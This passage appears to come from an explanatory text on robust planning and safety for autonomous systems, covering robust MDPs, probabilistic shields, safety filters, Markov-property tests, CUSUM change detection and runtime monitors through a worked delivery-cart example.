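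Suppose observers saw people at the cart's crossing on 3 of 30 approaches. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 27 per cent. A robust cart plans for 27 per cent, which makes the risk after two clear looks about 3 per cent. This exceeds the 2 per cent threshold from the earlier example, so the cart creeps forward.

Now suppose they saw people on 30 of 300 approaches. The interval narrows to about 7 to 14 per cent, the worst-case risk falls to 1.4 per cent, and the cart drives on. If a school then opens and the true risk rises to 3.7 per cent, the cart with more data makes the wrong choice, because the interval allowed for error from a small sample but not for a change in how often people are present.

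The worst case is hard to compute when one unknown affects several states. A variant of the clause game shows why, even though the agent has no choices. Chance picks a clause, and the agent passes through one state for each term in it. At a state for "x", the game ends with probability x, and at a state for "not x" it ends with probability 1 − x. The agent earns 1 if it gets through every state and nothing otherwise.

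Nature sets each variable anywhere between 0 and 1. It can bring the expected reward to zero only by making every clause true, so computing the worst case would also decide satisfiability. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, which often make optimization easier.

*Rectangularity* is the assumption that nature chooses separately for each state. In its simplest form, nature also chooses separately for each action, and the Bellman equation returns with one extra step:

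> V(s) = max over a of min over P(s, a) in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The program solves a small minimization problem for each state and action instead of one large problem. A weaker form of the assumption lets errors for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

The drawback is excess caution. In the clause example, nature can now make x true in one clause and false in another, so the calculated worst case is always zero, even though the real worst case for the earlier formula with four clauses in x and y is 0.25.

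The cart has the same problem if its makers know that one of the ten crossings on its route is near a school, but not which one. If people are present on 30 per cent of approaches at that crossing and 10 per cent at the others, the cart will meet people at 1.2 crossings per trip on average. A rectangular model allows all ten crossings to be near a school, so its worst-case average is 3.0. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only tractable kind unless the designer also restricts the rewards.

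A robust MDP also assumes that the agent sees the state. If the state description leaves out the van, every model in U leaves it out too.

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much sensor error a finished policy can tolerate. Their program searches for the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps the expected reward above a chosen limit. They name ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions, as one system that needs such validation. Its policy comes from an approximate sensor model and the assumption that uncertainty will vanish after the next step.

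The program handled simulated problems with tens of thousands of states. As with rectangularity, the more cautious calculation is easier. The program takes polynomial time if the sensor errors may change with the agent's history, but it can take exponential time if they stay fixed, as they would for a badly calibrated camera. The analysis assumes that the transition model is right and that the agent never receives an observation the original sensor model rules out.

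### Safety constraints and shields

A *constrained MDP* separates safety from reward. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and looks for the policy that solves:

> maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The limit d applies to an average. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) points out that such a constraint can still permit rare catastrophes. If d is 0.01 per trip, the cart may have either one minor bump with a cost of 1 every hundred trips or one fatal collision with a cost of 1,000 every 100,000 trips.

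A *shield* checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that are too dangerous. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state:

1. Before training, a form of value iteration calculates an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from each state, which is the risk if the agent does nothing but try to stay safe.
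2. The agent starts with a risk allowance, such as 1 per cent.
3. For each action, it divides its allowance among the states that may follow. Their average, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current allowance, and no state may get less than its lowest achievable risk.
4. The shield blocks any action for which no such division exists.

Suppose the risk allowance is 1 per cent, and an action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a blind crossing and otherwise leads to a street with no risk. If the lowest achievable risk at the crossing is 5 per cent, the action's risk is at least 0.5 per cent and the shield allows it. If the lowest achievable risk there is 20 per cent, the action's risk is at least 2 per cent and the shield blocks it.

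Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its allowance both during and after training. It did so in all their simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states, and it did significantly better than two standard methods for constrained problems. The agent learned more slowly with a shield than without one, especially when the shortest route was dangerous.

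The calculation requires the probability of every transition that affects safety, but not of others, such as those involving the coins in Pac-Man. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe knowing these probabilities as a strong assumption that most shielding methods make.

The cart example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose a delivery has two blind crossings, the cart looks twice at each, and all four looks are clear. The safety model assumes the camera's errors are independent, so the calculated risk of driving on is 1.0 per cent per crossing, or just under 2 per cent in total. A shield with an allowance of 2 per cent therefore lets the cart drive on at both.

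In reality, a parked van blocks both looks at each crossing, so the risk is 3.2 per cent per crossing and 6.3 per cent in total. Over 1,000 such deliveries, the guaranteed maximum is 20 collisions on average, but the cart has about 63. The proof is correct, but its model leaves out the vans. If the model assumed full observability, the calculated risk would be zero, and the shield would not intervene however small the allowance.

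Oh and colleagues set the stricter goal that failures must have zero probability. They use a *safety filter*, which replaces any action that could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. In simulated tests, their agents had no safety violations during training. They also cite earlier work that used learned filters for walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing.

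The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the rules of the world don't change. Zero probability is also a demanding standard on a street. If a child could step out from behind any parked van, the cart has to pass every van slowly enough to stop in time.

*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists as a research question whether any guarantee is possible when the dynamics are truly unknown.

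### Detecting a broken assumption

A test of the Markov property checks whether the past improves predictions once the present observation and action are known. Suppose that when the camera shows an empty road, a person appears within a second in 1 per cent of cases. In 50 of these cases, someone had walked behind a van a moment earlier, and a person appeared in five of those 50. If the past made no difference, even three or more appearances in 50 cases would happen only 1.4 per cent of the time, so the past almost certainly matters.

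Chengchun Shi and colleagues published a general version of this test in 2020 and tried it on simulated data and records from a mobile-health study. It uses machine learning to check for any remaining link between the past and the next observation. An engineer can add one past observation to the state, then two, and repeat the test until the link disappears. If the link remains, the problem probably needs a POMDP. Unlike Mysore's Markov violation score, a formal test controls the rate of false alarms.

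Passing the test does not prove that the Markov property holds. With only five cases of someone walking behind a van, the engineers would probably see no appearances even if the true rate were 10 per cent. The test also can't detect a hidden cause that left no trace in the recorded history.

*Change detection* checks whether conditions remain stationary while the system runs. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises when an observation is more likely under the changed conditions than under the original ones, and falls when it is less likely. The score never drops below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

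The cart's camera reports someone on 7 per cent of first looks before the school opens and on 21 per cent afterwards. Each sighting therefore adds ln(0.21/0.07) = 1.10 to the score, and each empty picture subtracts 0.16. After the school opens, the score rises by about 0.10 per approach on average.

| Average wait for a false alarm | Threshold | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 approaches | 6.9 | About 68 approaches |
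| At least 1,000,000 approaches | 13.8 | About 136 approaches |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, but the cart is exposed to the higher risk throughout that delay. Even if it looks twice, with independent errors, it will miss about two people in 68 approaches and about four in 136. The computation is trivial. Some theoretically optimal detectors, such as the one in MASTER, take far longer to react.

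CUSUM assumes that the designer knows roughly what the change will look like and that the observations are independent. A single group of children could violate the second assumption and trigger a false alarm. Two changes can also cancel out. If dirt on the lens raises the camera's miss rate to 77 per cent just as the school opens, the camera still reports someone on 7 per cent of looks, so the score shows nothing unusual.

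A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks a system while it operates. It can compare two estimates of a vehicle's position, as Rønning and colleagues did with recorded data, or raise an alarm when a particle planner runs out of particles. Monitors work best when something surprising happens. A safe crossing and a dangerous one would both produce an empty picture beside a parked van, so the monitor has nothing to detect.

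### Restricting the system

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to keep the system in places and conditions where its assumptions hold. Oh and colleagues describe an operating domain as the conditions under which a system should never have a specified kind of failure. Waymo narrowed its domain in 2026 by taking its cars off freeways and away from faster roads likely to flood.

A restriction like this needs almost no computation and works immediately, but makes the system less useful. It also assumes that the system can tell where its domain ends. A car can use a map to follow a rule against driving on freeways, but to follow a rule against entering construction zones it must recognize them, which Waymo's cars had failed to do.

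Better sensors can reveal hidden state, so the planner doesn't have to reason about it. Suppose the city installs a camera on the far side of the van that misses 10 per cent of people, independently of the cart's own camera. Of the 30 people the cart misses in 1,000 approaches, the new camera detects 27. When both cameras show an empty crossing, the chance that someone is there is 3 in 903, or 0.3 per cent, instead of 3.2 per cent. The cart can then drive on without any change to its planner. But the camera costs money, covers only one crossing and can fail, and the calculation again assumes independent errors.

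Many systems fall back on a *safe stop* when a monitor raises an alarm or a shield has no acceptable action left. For a slow cart on a quiet street, stopping is usually a good choice. On a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane, it may be more dangerous than driving on. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, and for a patient with sepsis, withholding treatment is itself risky.

Designers can choose a different fallback for each situation, such as clearing the tracks at a railway crossing or staying still after hitting a pedestrian. The system must then identify its situation, possibly just after its sensors or predictions have failed. Cruise's car used the wrong fallback because it misclassified the collision.
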